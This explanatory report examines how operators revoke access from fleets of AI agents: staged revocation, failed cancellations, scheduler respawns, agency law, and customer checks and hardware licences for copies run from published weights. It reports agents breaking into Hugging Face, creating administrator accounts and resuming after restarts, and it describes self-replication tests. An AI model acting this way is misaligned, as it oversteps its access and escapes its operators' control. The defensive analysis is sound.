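Kasselman and colleagues also say that short-lived credentials remove the risk of downtime from expiry. Automatic renewal prevents the outages that occur when an administrator forgets to replace a certificate, but the copies then need an issuer that is nearly always available. Microsoft's experiment with shorter lifetimes supports this concern, but it involved software on laptops and phones, so copies in data centres with good connections might have less trouble.

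In addition to token expiry, the draft allows any participant to subscribe to security events and forbids services to keep using stored tokens or decisions after they receive notice of a revocation. The purchasing fleet could combine five-minute tokens with pushed events. If the event failed to reach the gateways for 100 copies, the fleet would make about 9,750 calls after the revocation, compared with 92,000 if its tokens lasted an hour. The five-minute limit would not apply to sessions that another cloud had already issued in exchange for these tokens, so the manufacturer would have to end those sessions with that cloud's own tools.

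## When a revocation is complete

At noon the manufacturer revokes the purchasing deployment, and a few seconds later its control panel shows "revoked". An engineer could take this to mean that the issuer has recorded the decision, that every gateway now refuses the copies, or that the supplier will receive no more orders. These are separate claims, because the issuer can record a revocation that never reaches some gateways, and an order already in a queue can reach the supplier even though every gateway refuses the copy that sent it.

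### Six stages from decision to effect

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues divide the path of a pushed revocation into six stages. In their design, a server called the receiver accepts security events from the issuer and passes them on to a group of gateways.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending system has stored a signed event for delivery |
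| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the event |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden call has taken effect at any of these gateways during a set period |

The revocation is complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. C1 to C3 show that the message is making progress, but C0 to C3 alone are not enough to tell whether the revocation succeeded. To prove this, Liu and colleagues compare two cases in which the receiver stores the event. In the first, all its gateways begin to refuse the copies. In the second, its connection to one gateway is down, and that gateway lets an order through. The records from C0 to C3 are identical, so any rule based on them must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. Instead of evidence from the gateways, one could rely on a guarantee about how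 they behave when they receive no messages, such as the ten-minute leases described earlier.

Receipts from every gateway don't prove that a revocation is complete, because a gateway may have let an order through before it stored the refusal. Liu and colleagues compared three rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly declared the other seven complete, and a rule that stopped at C4 wrongly declared five of them complete. Their own program, which also waits for C5, made no mistakes, but they wrote the labels used to judge it, so the simpler rules' errors are more informative.

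The program keeps a fixed list of gateways and calls, and reports the revocation as complete, partial, indeterminate or violated. If a forbidden call takes effect, the verdict remains "violated" even if the missing receipt arrives a minute later.

### An experiment with a blocked receiver

Liu and colleagues tested the gap between C3 and C4 on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight gateways in three zones received revocations through two receivers, A and B, each serving four gateways. The researchers replayed 225 calls. Each call would create a file or a database row if a gateway allowed it, so they could count the effects without relying on what the gateways reported.

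Each of the 30 blocks in a run had a normal delivery phase, a fault phase and a recovery phase. During the fault, a network rule stopped receiver B from contacting its gateways but left its connection to the issuer working.

| Phase | Receiver B has stored the event | Receipts from B's four gateways | Calls that took effect, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Fault | Yes | 0 | 112 |
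| Recovery | Yes | 4 | 0 |

Every block gave these numbers, and so did all 30 blocks of a second run on newly built machines. The results were this regular because the researchers injected the fault themselves and had assigned exactly 112 of the calls to B's gateways. The experiment shows that a revocation can fail after the receiver has acknowledged it, but not how often this happens in practice.

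A replay also cannot show how an agent reacts to losing access, so the researchers gave ten file and database tasks to an existing test agent running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini. They ran each task twice under each condition and revoked the agent's access after its first tool call. With normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls in total, but the gateways refused them all and nothing changed. With the fault, it made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases.

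After a refusal, the agent tried about two more times per run and then stopped. A more persistent agent might keep looking for a gateway that had missed the revocation. The test is also weak evidence about competent agents, since this one completed only 4 of its 60 task runs.

Resending the event is not straightforward, because once receiver B has acknowledged it, the issuer's sending system treats it as delivered and B will not get it again by asking for undelivered events. The system therefore needs a way to detect missing receipts. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues suppressed direct delivery to half of them and added a separate repair path. Each gateway then allowed an average of 1.7 forbidden calls, compared with 50.5 when gateways checked a published log at intervals. The repair needed 9.5 messages per gateway, which exceeded the researchers' preset limit of 8.1.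 At that rate, a manufacturer with 40 gateways would need 380 messages, which is a very small load.

### Work that no longer needs the token

Suppose all 40 gateways confirm the revocation within five seconds, and no purchasing copy gets an order through in the next ten minutes. The revocation is then complete for those gateways and that period. It does not stop the 200 orders that the copies queued before noon, which a dispatch program sends to the supplier at 18:00 with its own valid credential.

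In their paper on long-running agents, Zhu and Wang use the term "carrier" for anything that can preserve or exercise authority after the original program has stopped. The purchasing fleet could leave several carriers behind.

| Carrier | Example | Why it outlasts the copy's token |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | An order waits for the 18:00 dispatch | The dispatch program has its own credential |
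| Scheduled job | A copy has set up a weekly reorder of valves | The job gets a new credential each week |
| Reservation | The supplier holds 10,000 valves and confirms the sale at 17:00 | The supplier checked the token when it made the reservation and does not check again |
| Derived credential | A copy has opened a session in cloud B | Cloud B issued the session's credential itself |
| Delegated task | An outside agent is negotiating a delivery date | The outside agent has its own credentials |

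Ordinary cloud software leaves the same things behind, but engineers can read its code to find out which queues and timers it uses. An agent chooses its tools as it works, so the manufacturer has to reconstruct the list of carriers from logs and will miss any that were not logged.

### Why cancelling a task may not stop it

The main agent protocols have a command for cancelling unfinished work. In the Model Context Protocol (2025), which connects agents to tools, one side sends the other a notification with the number of the request to stop, but support for cancellation is optional. A newer extension of the protocol for long-running tasks has a separate cancel command. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents pass tasks to one another, also lets the sender cancel a task.

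Zhu and Wang stress that both protocols treat cancellation as a request. An acknowledgement means that the other side has accepted the request or tried to act on it, and work already passed to a third party may continue. They consider this design sensible because no protocol can promise to recall an action that can no longer be undone.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six common agent frameworks by cancelling a run while one of its tools was still working. In all six, the tool could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled to the calling program. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which Python cannot safely interrupt. In three of those five, the same tool stopped cleanly when Khan wrote it in a form that Python can interrupt. Whether a cancelled order still reaches the supplier can therefore depend on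 how the tool was written, which the person cancelling the order never sees.

Temporal, a system that companies use to run long jobs reliably, had the same problem unless the tool regularly reported its progress, because Temporal delivers cancellations through those reports. Khan's tests used minimal programs without a language model, so they show what the frameworks allow, not how often this behavior causes harm. Khan also collected 13 public incident reports, including some about failed cancellations.

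A successful cancellation may still come too late if other agents have already used the cancelled agent's output. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) planted faulty data in multi-agent workflows. When they used A2A to cancel only the faulty agent, harmful actions still followed in 30 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented harm in all 42 runs but also lost all the sound work in progress.

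Clearing the queues would not have helped much. When the alarm came, 76 harmful actions could still be prevented, and only one of them had already been issued. The other 75 would have come from steps the agents had not yet begun.

### The cut, the barriers and messages in transit

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for establishing that a revoked grant can no longer cause anything new. They call this state quiescence. For the purchasing fleet, it would work as follows:

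1. The issuer makes the cut. In one indivisible step, it records that the grant has ended and fixes the list of providers and messages to check. Nobody can issue or delegate anything under the grant after this.
2. Each provider that can carry out an order installs a barrier, which refuses any later request that depends on the grant. The check takes place at the last moment before the order becomes binding, so it also catches orders that were already waiting.
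3. The provider signs a receipt for each order that it accepted before its barrier was in place, including orders accepted after the cut.
4. Each provider reports its open tasks, its timers, and the messages it has sent and received under the grant.
5. A verifier combines the reports and matches every message that somebody sent with a record of how it ended.

The last step is necessary because an order can still be in transit between providers when every provider truthfully reports that it has nothing left to do. Suppose a program in cloud A sends an order to cloud B just before noon, and the network delays it. At 12:01 cloud A reports that its outgoing queue is empty and cloud B reports that it has no purchasing orders, but the order doesn't reach cloud B until 12:02.

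If each message has a unique number, the verifier can see that cloud A sent message 8812 and that it hasn't been accepted, refused or expired. Comparing totals would be less reliable, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out. Computer scientists developed this kind of accounting decades ago to detect when a program running on many machines has finished. Zhu and Wang apply it to a single grant, so that an agent with another valid grant can continue while the revoked one is closed down.

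The verifier can reach three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that all the evidence is present and nothing remains open. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier has found something specific still open, such as an active timer or an unmatched message. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. The manufacturer cannot turn an indeterminate verdict into a quiescent one just by waiting. If a supplier offers no way to query an order, block it or let it expire, the verdict will always be indeterminate, because the verifier cannot tell from the supplier's silence whether an order is pending.

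A quiescent verdict does not undo actions that have already taken effect. If the supplier accepted the order for 10,000 valves before its barrier was in place, the order stands. Cancelling it is a new action, and the manufacturer needs a person or another program to do it because the purchasing copies no longer have access.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases. In several of them, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the attempt to stop it began.

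| Attempt to stop the worker | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The worker acknowledged the cancellation, and the action went through |
| Cut without a barrier | 1 | The action went through |
| Cut with a barrier | 2 | The barrier refused the action |

The other cases covered problems such as restarts, missing evidence and messages in transit. All 17 cases gave the expected result. However, Zhu and Wang wrote the software, the cases and the expected results themselves. They also wrote a separate checker, which agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records they had altered to look valid. No outside provider took part, and the actions were only entries in a local record. The tests make it credible that the software follows the design, but they don't show whether real suppliers would install such barriers and sign such receipts.

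A gate built by Khan provides better evidence that a barrier can work with existing agent software. It sits outside the agent framework and refuses any action from a cancelled run. The gate blocked every failure the tests had found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. Like the manufacturer's budget counter, it controls only the actions that pass through it.

### When the scheduler replaces stopped copies

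A scheduler configured to keep 1,000 copies running treats a stopped copy as a failure and starts another. If replacing the copies takes ten seconds and the manufacturer shuts down the whole fleet at noon, 1,000 new copies are running at 12:00:10, and the shutdown has prevented about 5,000 calls.

Replacement copies get new credentials because they run approved software in an approved place, and so pass the same attestation as the copies they replace. Each has a new key, token and copy identifier, so a block has to cover something broader than any of these, such as the deployment or the grant.

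If a web server crashes or an intruder steals its key, automatically replacing it with a fresh server and a new key usually solves the problem. But an agent's replacement may start with the same fault, because it has the same instructions and shared memory and reads the same catalogue. It may also get the same task, since many queues pass unfinished work to the next available worker. The copy that replaces copy 217 could therefore receive the same valve order and read the same planted entry.

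Restarting can also repeat work the old copy had finished. Khan found that when LangGraph resumes a step that was waiting for approval, it reruns the step from the beginning, so an order the agent had placed earlier in that step went out twice.

An incident in July 2026 shows that revoking credentials is not enough if the cause remains. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company revoked credentials and rebuilt an internal service in response to unauthorised activity by its agents. It then resumed its tests, and by 8 July agents had re-established the activity. Zhan and colleagues point out that these were newly started agents. OpenAI had restarted the tests deliberately, but a scheduler that replaces agents automatically could produce the same result without anyone deciding to restart them.

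If the manufacturer stops issuing credentials but leaves the scheduler running, new copies start, fail to get a token and exit, and the scheduler starts more. If 1,000 copies each try once every ten seconds, they send 100 useless requests a second to an issuer that other programs also need.

Replacement must be suspended in all three clouds, because each has its own scheduler. Other automatic systems may also reverse the change. An autoscaler might add copies when unfilled orders pile up, and a deployment tool might restore the number of copies to the configured 1,000.

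### The order of steps for the whole fleet

The manufacturer has to take six steps to revoke the purchasing deployment. Their order matters because running copies, schedulers and queues can undo a step taken too early.

1. Stop issuing. The issuer refuses new tokens, renewals and exchanges for the deployment, including for copies that do not exist yet. Administrators in the other clouds disable the federation rules that admit it.
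2. Stop replacement. Engineers suspend the schedulers in all three clouds, along with any autoscaler or deployment tool that could start more purchasing copies.
3. Invalidate existing access. The issuer cancels refresh tokens and pushes a revocation event for the deployment. Each outside cloud ends the sessions that it has already granted.
4. Confirm at the gateways. The manufacturer collects a receipt from every gateway on its list and follows up those that are missing.
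5. Close pending work. Engineers shut down the remaining copies, empty the queues, delete timers, release reservations and withdraw delegated tasks.
6. Verify effects. The manufacturer compares the supplier's record of orders with its own.

If the manufacturer invalidated the old tokens at noon but kept issuing new ones until 12:02, the copies would obtain new five-minute tokens within seconds of the first refusal. They would keep their access until about 12:05 and could make 150,000 calls, or place 500 orders. The manufacturer also has to stop replacing failed copies before it invalidates the tokens, because copies that lose access tend to fail, and each failure would start a new copy that might be given an unfinished order.

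Engineers should clear the queues later, because running copies can refill them. If they emptied the dispatch queue at 12:01 while three gateways still accepted requests from the fleet, the copies could add more orders at 12:02. However, engineers should immediately pause anything that is about to take effect. If the dispatch were due at 12:03 instead of 18:00, they should pause it first and sort through the orders afterwards. They should also save the copies' memory before shutting them down, because it may show which copies read the planted entry and what work they passed on.

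Suppose 37 of the 40 gateways return receipts within five seconds, and each gateway serves 25 copies. The other three still accept up to 75 copies. With five-minute tokens and a two-minute allowance for clock differences, those copies lose access by 12:07 even if the three gateways never receive the event. Until then, the 75 copies could make 15,750 calls, enough for about 50 orders. The manufacturer could stop the copies sooner by disconnecting the three gateways, but that would also cut off the invoice checker and any other program that uses those gateways.

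If only part of the fleet is under suspicion, the manufacturer can briefly pause every copy, then release the sound ones. Zhan and colleagues use this method. Their system first blocks more than it needs to, and lifts a block only after every site has confirmed the restrictions that will remain. On a test network with three sites, the median time to confirmation was 0.18 seconds. A pause that short barely disrupts the purchasing fleet, so the manufacturer can use it before revoking access in stages.

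The method was much slower with more sites. With 63 sites, the central log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. The system correctly kept its blocks in place and did not report the fault as contained, but harmful actions still got through in 21 of 22 runs because it detected them too late.

For the final step, the manufacturer should rely on the supplier's records of what it received, because a gateway that missed the revocation may also be missing from the manufacturer's list. The manufacturer should also check that the invoice checker still works, because a gateway that refuses everything would also produce no forbidden orders.

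The observation period has to be long enough for the slowest carrier to act. Ten minutes would be enough to catch a gateway that still accepts old tokens, but would miss the 18:00 dispatch and the weekly reorder. The manufacturer could report at 12:07 that the copies have lost access through its gateways, then wait a week before reporting that their orders have stopped.

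## Who can revoke access, and which copies revocation cannot reach

The manufacturer's plan for revoking the purchasing deployment's access relies on the three cloud providers and the supplier. They can also cut the agent off on their own initiative, as can the company that provides the model.

### What each party can withdraw

| Party | What it can withdraw | Effect on the fleet | What continues |
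|---|---|---|---|
| The valve buyer | Her grant | 50 copies can no longer order valves | The other 950 copies |
| The manufacturer | The deployment's identity, federation rules and schedulers | No copy can get a new token from the home issuer | Sessions that other clouds have already granted |
| The model provider | Access to the model | No copy can choose its next step | Queued orders and scheduled jobs |
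| Cloud A | The manufacturer's account and machines | 500 copies stop | 500 copies in clouds B and C |
| The supplier | Its acceptance of the agent's credentials | No copy can order from this supplier | Orders from other suppliers |
| A court or regulator | Whatever it can order somebody else to withdraw | Depends on who receives the order | Anything outside its jurisdiction |

Suppose cloud A closes the manufacturer's account at noon because it suspects an intrusion. Half the fleet stops, but the 500 copies in clouds B and C make another 900,000 calls in the next hour, and they may take over the orders that the copies in cloud A left unfinished.

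If all 1,000 copies use the model provider's servers, the provider can cut them all off at once, and without replies from the model the copies cannot plan another order. But their credentials remain valid, so an intruder who has copied one can still use it. Some operators also set up a second provider's model as a backup, and their copies might resume within seconds.

The manufacturer comes closest to being able to stop the fleet alone, because it can shut down its machines through its account with each cloud. But it depends on three companies to carry out its instructions, and it cannot recall a task that an outside agent is already performing. It may be unable to act at all if an intruder controls its administrators' accounts or it has gone out of business. Someone else would then have to start the revocation, and the clouds and the supplier would need a reason to follow that party's instructions.

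The three clouds and the supplier have to agree in advance on who may send a revocation signal, what it covers and how quickly they will act. If they all act within five minutes, the fleet makes at most 150,000 more calls. If cloud C has no such agreement, its 200 copies can continue until their sessions expire.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing these agreements as contracts that software can enforce. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry links every agent to a person or company responsible for it. Each organisation runs a checkpoint called a legal interlock, which checks an agent's proposed act against the relevant contracts before allowing it. The contracts list the events that trigger revocation, such as a breach, an instruction from the responsible person, a ruling by an authority with power over the parties, or the creation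 of an unregistered copy. When one occurs, a central program sends the revocation to the agent's own interlock, and the system passes it on to the organisations the agent deals with. Revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, so nobody has to revoke each sub-agent separately.

The contracts can also delay revocation by giving the operator time to fix a breach. If that period were 24 hours, the purchasing fleet could make 43.2 million calls before losing access. Such a delay might be reasonable for a late payment but not for a planted instruction, so Blycha and colleagues let the period depend on what triggers revocation. Where a complete stop would cause large losses, they allow the parties to narrow the agent's permissions instead. AULA is a design, and they list testing it among the open questions. It would help the manufacturer only with organisations that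 install an interlock.

### How two companies divided the work in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in July | Response |
|---|---|
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun a wider, precautionary replacement |
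| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by its own agents |
| 20 | OpenAI removes 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, blocks the test from running, and finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored |
| 23 | OpenAI has shut down all work using the family of research models involved, and locked their weights |
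| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face could revoke its credentials without knowing whose agents had taken them. It had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had found when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give a time for each replacement, but OpenAI says the agents stored material from Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, so the stolen credentials probably worked for about a week at most.

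Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. It connected them with the intrusion four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public, then took another three days to shut down the model family, except for one version it missed. A shared channel for reporting suspicious agents might have shortened the initial four-day delay.

As in the Salesloft Drift breach, each company could revoke only the access it controlled. The agents had also used already publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. OpenAI could not revoke those credentials. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) said it was notifying the services' owners.

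### Mistaken and malicious revocations

Letting more parties stop the fleet increases the chance that one of them stops it wrongly. Suppose the manufacturer has 40 suppliers, and each has a 1% chance per year of sending a mistaken revocation. If every supplier could stop the whole fleet, the chance of at least one wrongful stop per year would be 33%. An attacker could also stop the fleet by breaking into only the supplier with the weakest security. At $50 a copy, a wrongful stop would cost $50,000, plus another $500,000 if a factory ran out of parts.

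The manufacturer can reduce this risk by limiting what each party's signature can revoke. A supplier's signature should be enough to refuse orders to that supplier, and cloud A's signature should be enough to end sessions in cloud A. Neither should stop copies elsewhere, although either could prompt the manufacturer to investigate. Each revocation message also needs a timestamp and a unique number. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine revocation in March and resend it in June, after the manufacturer had restored access.

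A signature does not protect the fleet if an attacker has stolen the signing key or tricked an administrator into signing. The manufacturer can therefore require two people to approve revoking the whole fleet's access. But if the second person takes ten minutes to respond, the fleet makes 300,000 calls in the meantime.

A temporary pause avoids most of this delay. One person could suspend the fleet for up to 15 minutes, and a second would have to confirm the revocation before the pause ended. A dishonest administrator could stop purchasing for only 15 minutes if the system also limited how often one person could do this. If nobody could reach the second approver, the copies could return with permission to read stock records but not to place orders.

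The system should also keep a signed record of who revoked what, when and why. The manufacturer needs this to work out which copies to restore, and perhaps to claim its losses from whoever made the mistake. To restore access, the issuer should give the copies new credentials, since somebody may have copied the old ones.

If the administrators log in through the disabled issuer, they cannot log in to enable it again and restore access. Companies commonly keep an emergency administrator account for this, with its password in a safe. A two-hour stop would also leave a backlog of 12,000 orders. Buyers may have placed some of these by hand, so the manufacturer should check for duplicates before releasing them.

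Controls meant for attackers can also block defenders. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines, and recommends having such a model ready before an incident. The manufacturer likewise needs a way to buy urgent parts without the agent.

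### Orders placed before the supplier has notice

Suppose the manufacturer revokes the fleet's access at noon, but the message doesn't reach the supplier. At 12:20 a copy orders $80 worth of valves with a token valid until 12:55, and the supplier ships them. The manufacturer may still have to pay, even though it had already withdrawn the agent's authority.

Agency law, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the manufacturer has allowed the agent to do. Apparent (or ostensible) authority depends on what the manufacturer has led the supplier to believe. Blycha and colleagues point out that revocation ends actual authority but doesn't by itself end apparent authority.

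The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under section 3.11, apparent authority ends when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man had presented his wife to a trader as having authority to buy for him. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but the trader didn't know this and continued to supply goods. The court held the husband liable for the price.

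The supplier's belief has to be reasonable. If the agent has always ordered about 100 valves and then orders 10,000, the supplier may have reason to doubt the order even if it has received no notice of revocation.

Both authorities concern human agents, and the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. A court might therefore treat the $80 order as the manufacturer's own act, without asking about apparent authority. The manufacturer is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

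The manufacturer has to consider both when each gateway starts refusing the copies and when each supplier receives notice of the revocation. Under AULA, a contract could provide that the supplier has notice as soon as the registry records the revocation. The contract could also require the supplier to verify the agent's authority before each order. A supplier that accepted a credential that had failed this check would struggle to show that its reliance on the credential was reasonable.

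The first of these terms favours the manufacturer. If the message arrives ten minutes after the registry records the revocation, the supplier bears the loss on anything it ships in between, even though it could not have known about the revocation. A supplier might reasonably insist that notice begins when the message arrives, or that the manufacturer pays for orders accepted before then.

A contract also binds only its parties. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a registry entry counts as notice to anyone else depends on legislation. Until a law makes it count, the manufacturer should notify every supplier the fleet has dealt with and keep proof that each received the message.

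### Copies that need no provider's permission

Revocation works only where somebody checks a credential. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or somebody leaks them, anyone with suitable machines can run the model. The developer cannot revoke that access, because the copies never contact its servers. OpenAI could shut down its research model in July because it controlled the machines and the weights.

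AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two recent models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, users can cheaply remove the refusals trained into such a model, and its developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies that other people host.

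Revocation still protects the manufacturer's own accounts. An intruder who runs a purchasing agent from published weights cannot order in the manufacturer's name without a credential that the supplier accepts. If the copy has inherited keys from a genuine one, it loses access once services refuse those keys. Under AULA, participating organisations would also refuse every unregistered agent. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that this would not prevent anyone from running published weights on outside hardware. It would only reduce what such a copy could obtain from those organisations.

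The copy also needs machines, money and accounts, which somebody normally has to provide. AISI has tested whether AI models could get these and then copy themselves without human help. Its RepliBench tests cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining machines, installing a copy on them, and keeping it running. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. In one task, an agent has to install copies of itself across a network, and each copy then has to do the same.

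On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and machines and had more trouble installing copies and keeping them running.

AISI says that the models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If each of the four stages independently succeeded 60% of the time, all four would succeed in about 13% of attempts. That figure is only a rough guide, because success varied between stages and a program can try again after a failure. AISI had also not yet found evidence that models attempt to copy themselves spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI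 finds*.

These results are for models from 2025 or earlier. In 2026 the research group Palisade instructed newer models to break into other machines on a test network and copy themselves there, and some succeeded. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly objects that the researchers deliberately made the machines vulnerable. He adds that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be easy to notice. His objection is strongest for large models on well-monitored networks.

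### Customer checks and hardware licences

A cloud company can verify its customers' identities before renting them machines, as banks already do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers. The check works regardless of which model or credentials an agent uses. If a copy causes harm, the company can close the account and tell investigators who opened it. Some online services cannot tell investigators this today because, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes, they know their users only by pseudonyms.

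Checking a customer's identity when an account is opened does not stop an intruder who takes over the account later. The four accounts that OpenAI's agents used in July belonged to other people, so verifying the owners' identities would not have kept the agents out. An agent might also pass the check with false documents. In AISI's tests, models did comparatively well at this stage, though the checks were simplified.

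Customers who fail the check can look for a cloud company with looser rules, perhaps in another country. Honest customers must hand over identity documents, which the cloud company must then protect. A rule that applied only to very large customers would spare most people this, but it could miss a copy of an agent, which may need only a single server.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), from the American policy institute RAND, examines a scheme in which an AI chip needs a signed licence that its owner has to renew. The chip checks the licence itself, so the licensing body could stop any program running on it, including a copy running from leaked weights, by refusing the next renewal.

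Revoking access through a licence of this kind is slow and imprecise. If licences last 30 days, the average chip works for another 15 days after the decision to revoke it, during which one purchasing copy could make 648,000 calls. When the licence expires, every program on the chip stops, including those of customers who have done nothing wrong. As with short-lived tokens, a shorter licence would reduce the delay but make data centres depend more on the licensing body.

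That body would also be an attractive target, because an attacker could steal its signing key to license forbidden chips, or block renewals to shut down data centres around the world. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in 2025 that building off switches into chips would help hackers and hostile states. The scheme would not cover chips already sold without the mechanism, and a skilled owner might disable it on newer ones.

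The table compares the two methods for a copy that runs from published weights.

| Where the copy runs | Customer checks | Hardware licence |
|---|---|---|
| A server rented under a real name | The cloud can close the account and identify the customer | The chip stops when the licence expires |
| A server rented under a false name | The cloud can refuse only if it detects the false name | The chip stops when the licence expires |
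| A server in somebody else's account | The genuine customer has passed the check | The chip stops, along with the customer's own work |
| A household device | There is no check | The device has no licensed chip |

The last row may become more important. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether small models could spread through poorly secured consumer devices. According to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*, the researchers ran a model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. Small models could complete individual steps but struggled with the whole process. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. However, Qazinform adds that they needed separate computing infrastructure.

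Anthropic roughly projected that small models might be able to do this alone by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It expected such copies to spread slowly, but no one would be able to switch them off from a central point, and they would need no cloud account or payment. Stopping them would depend on the people who make, own and connect the devices. Anthropic recommended better device security, monitoring for unusual network traffic, and isolating infected machines.
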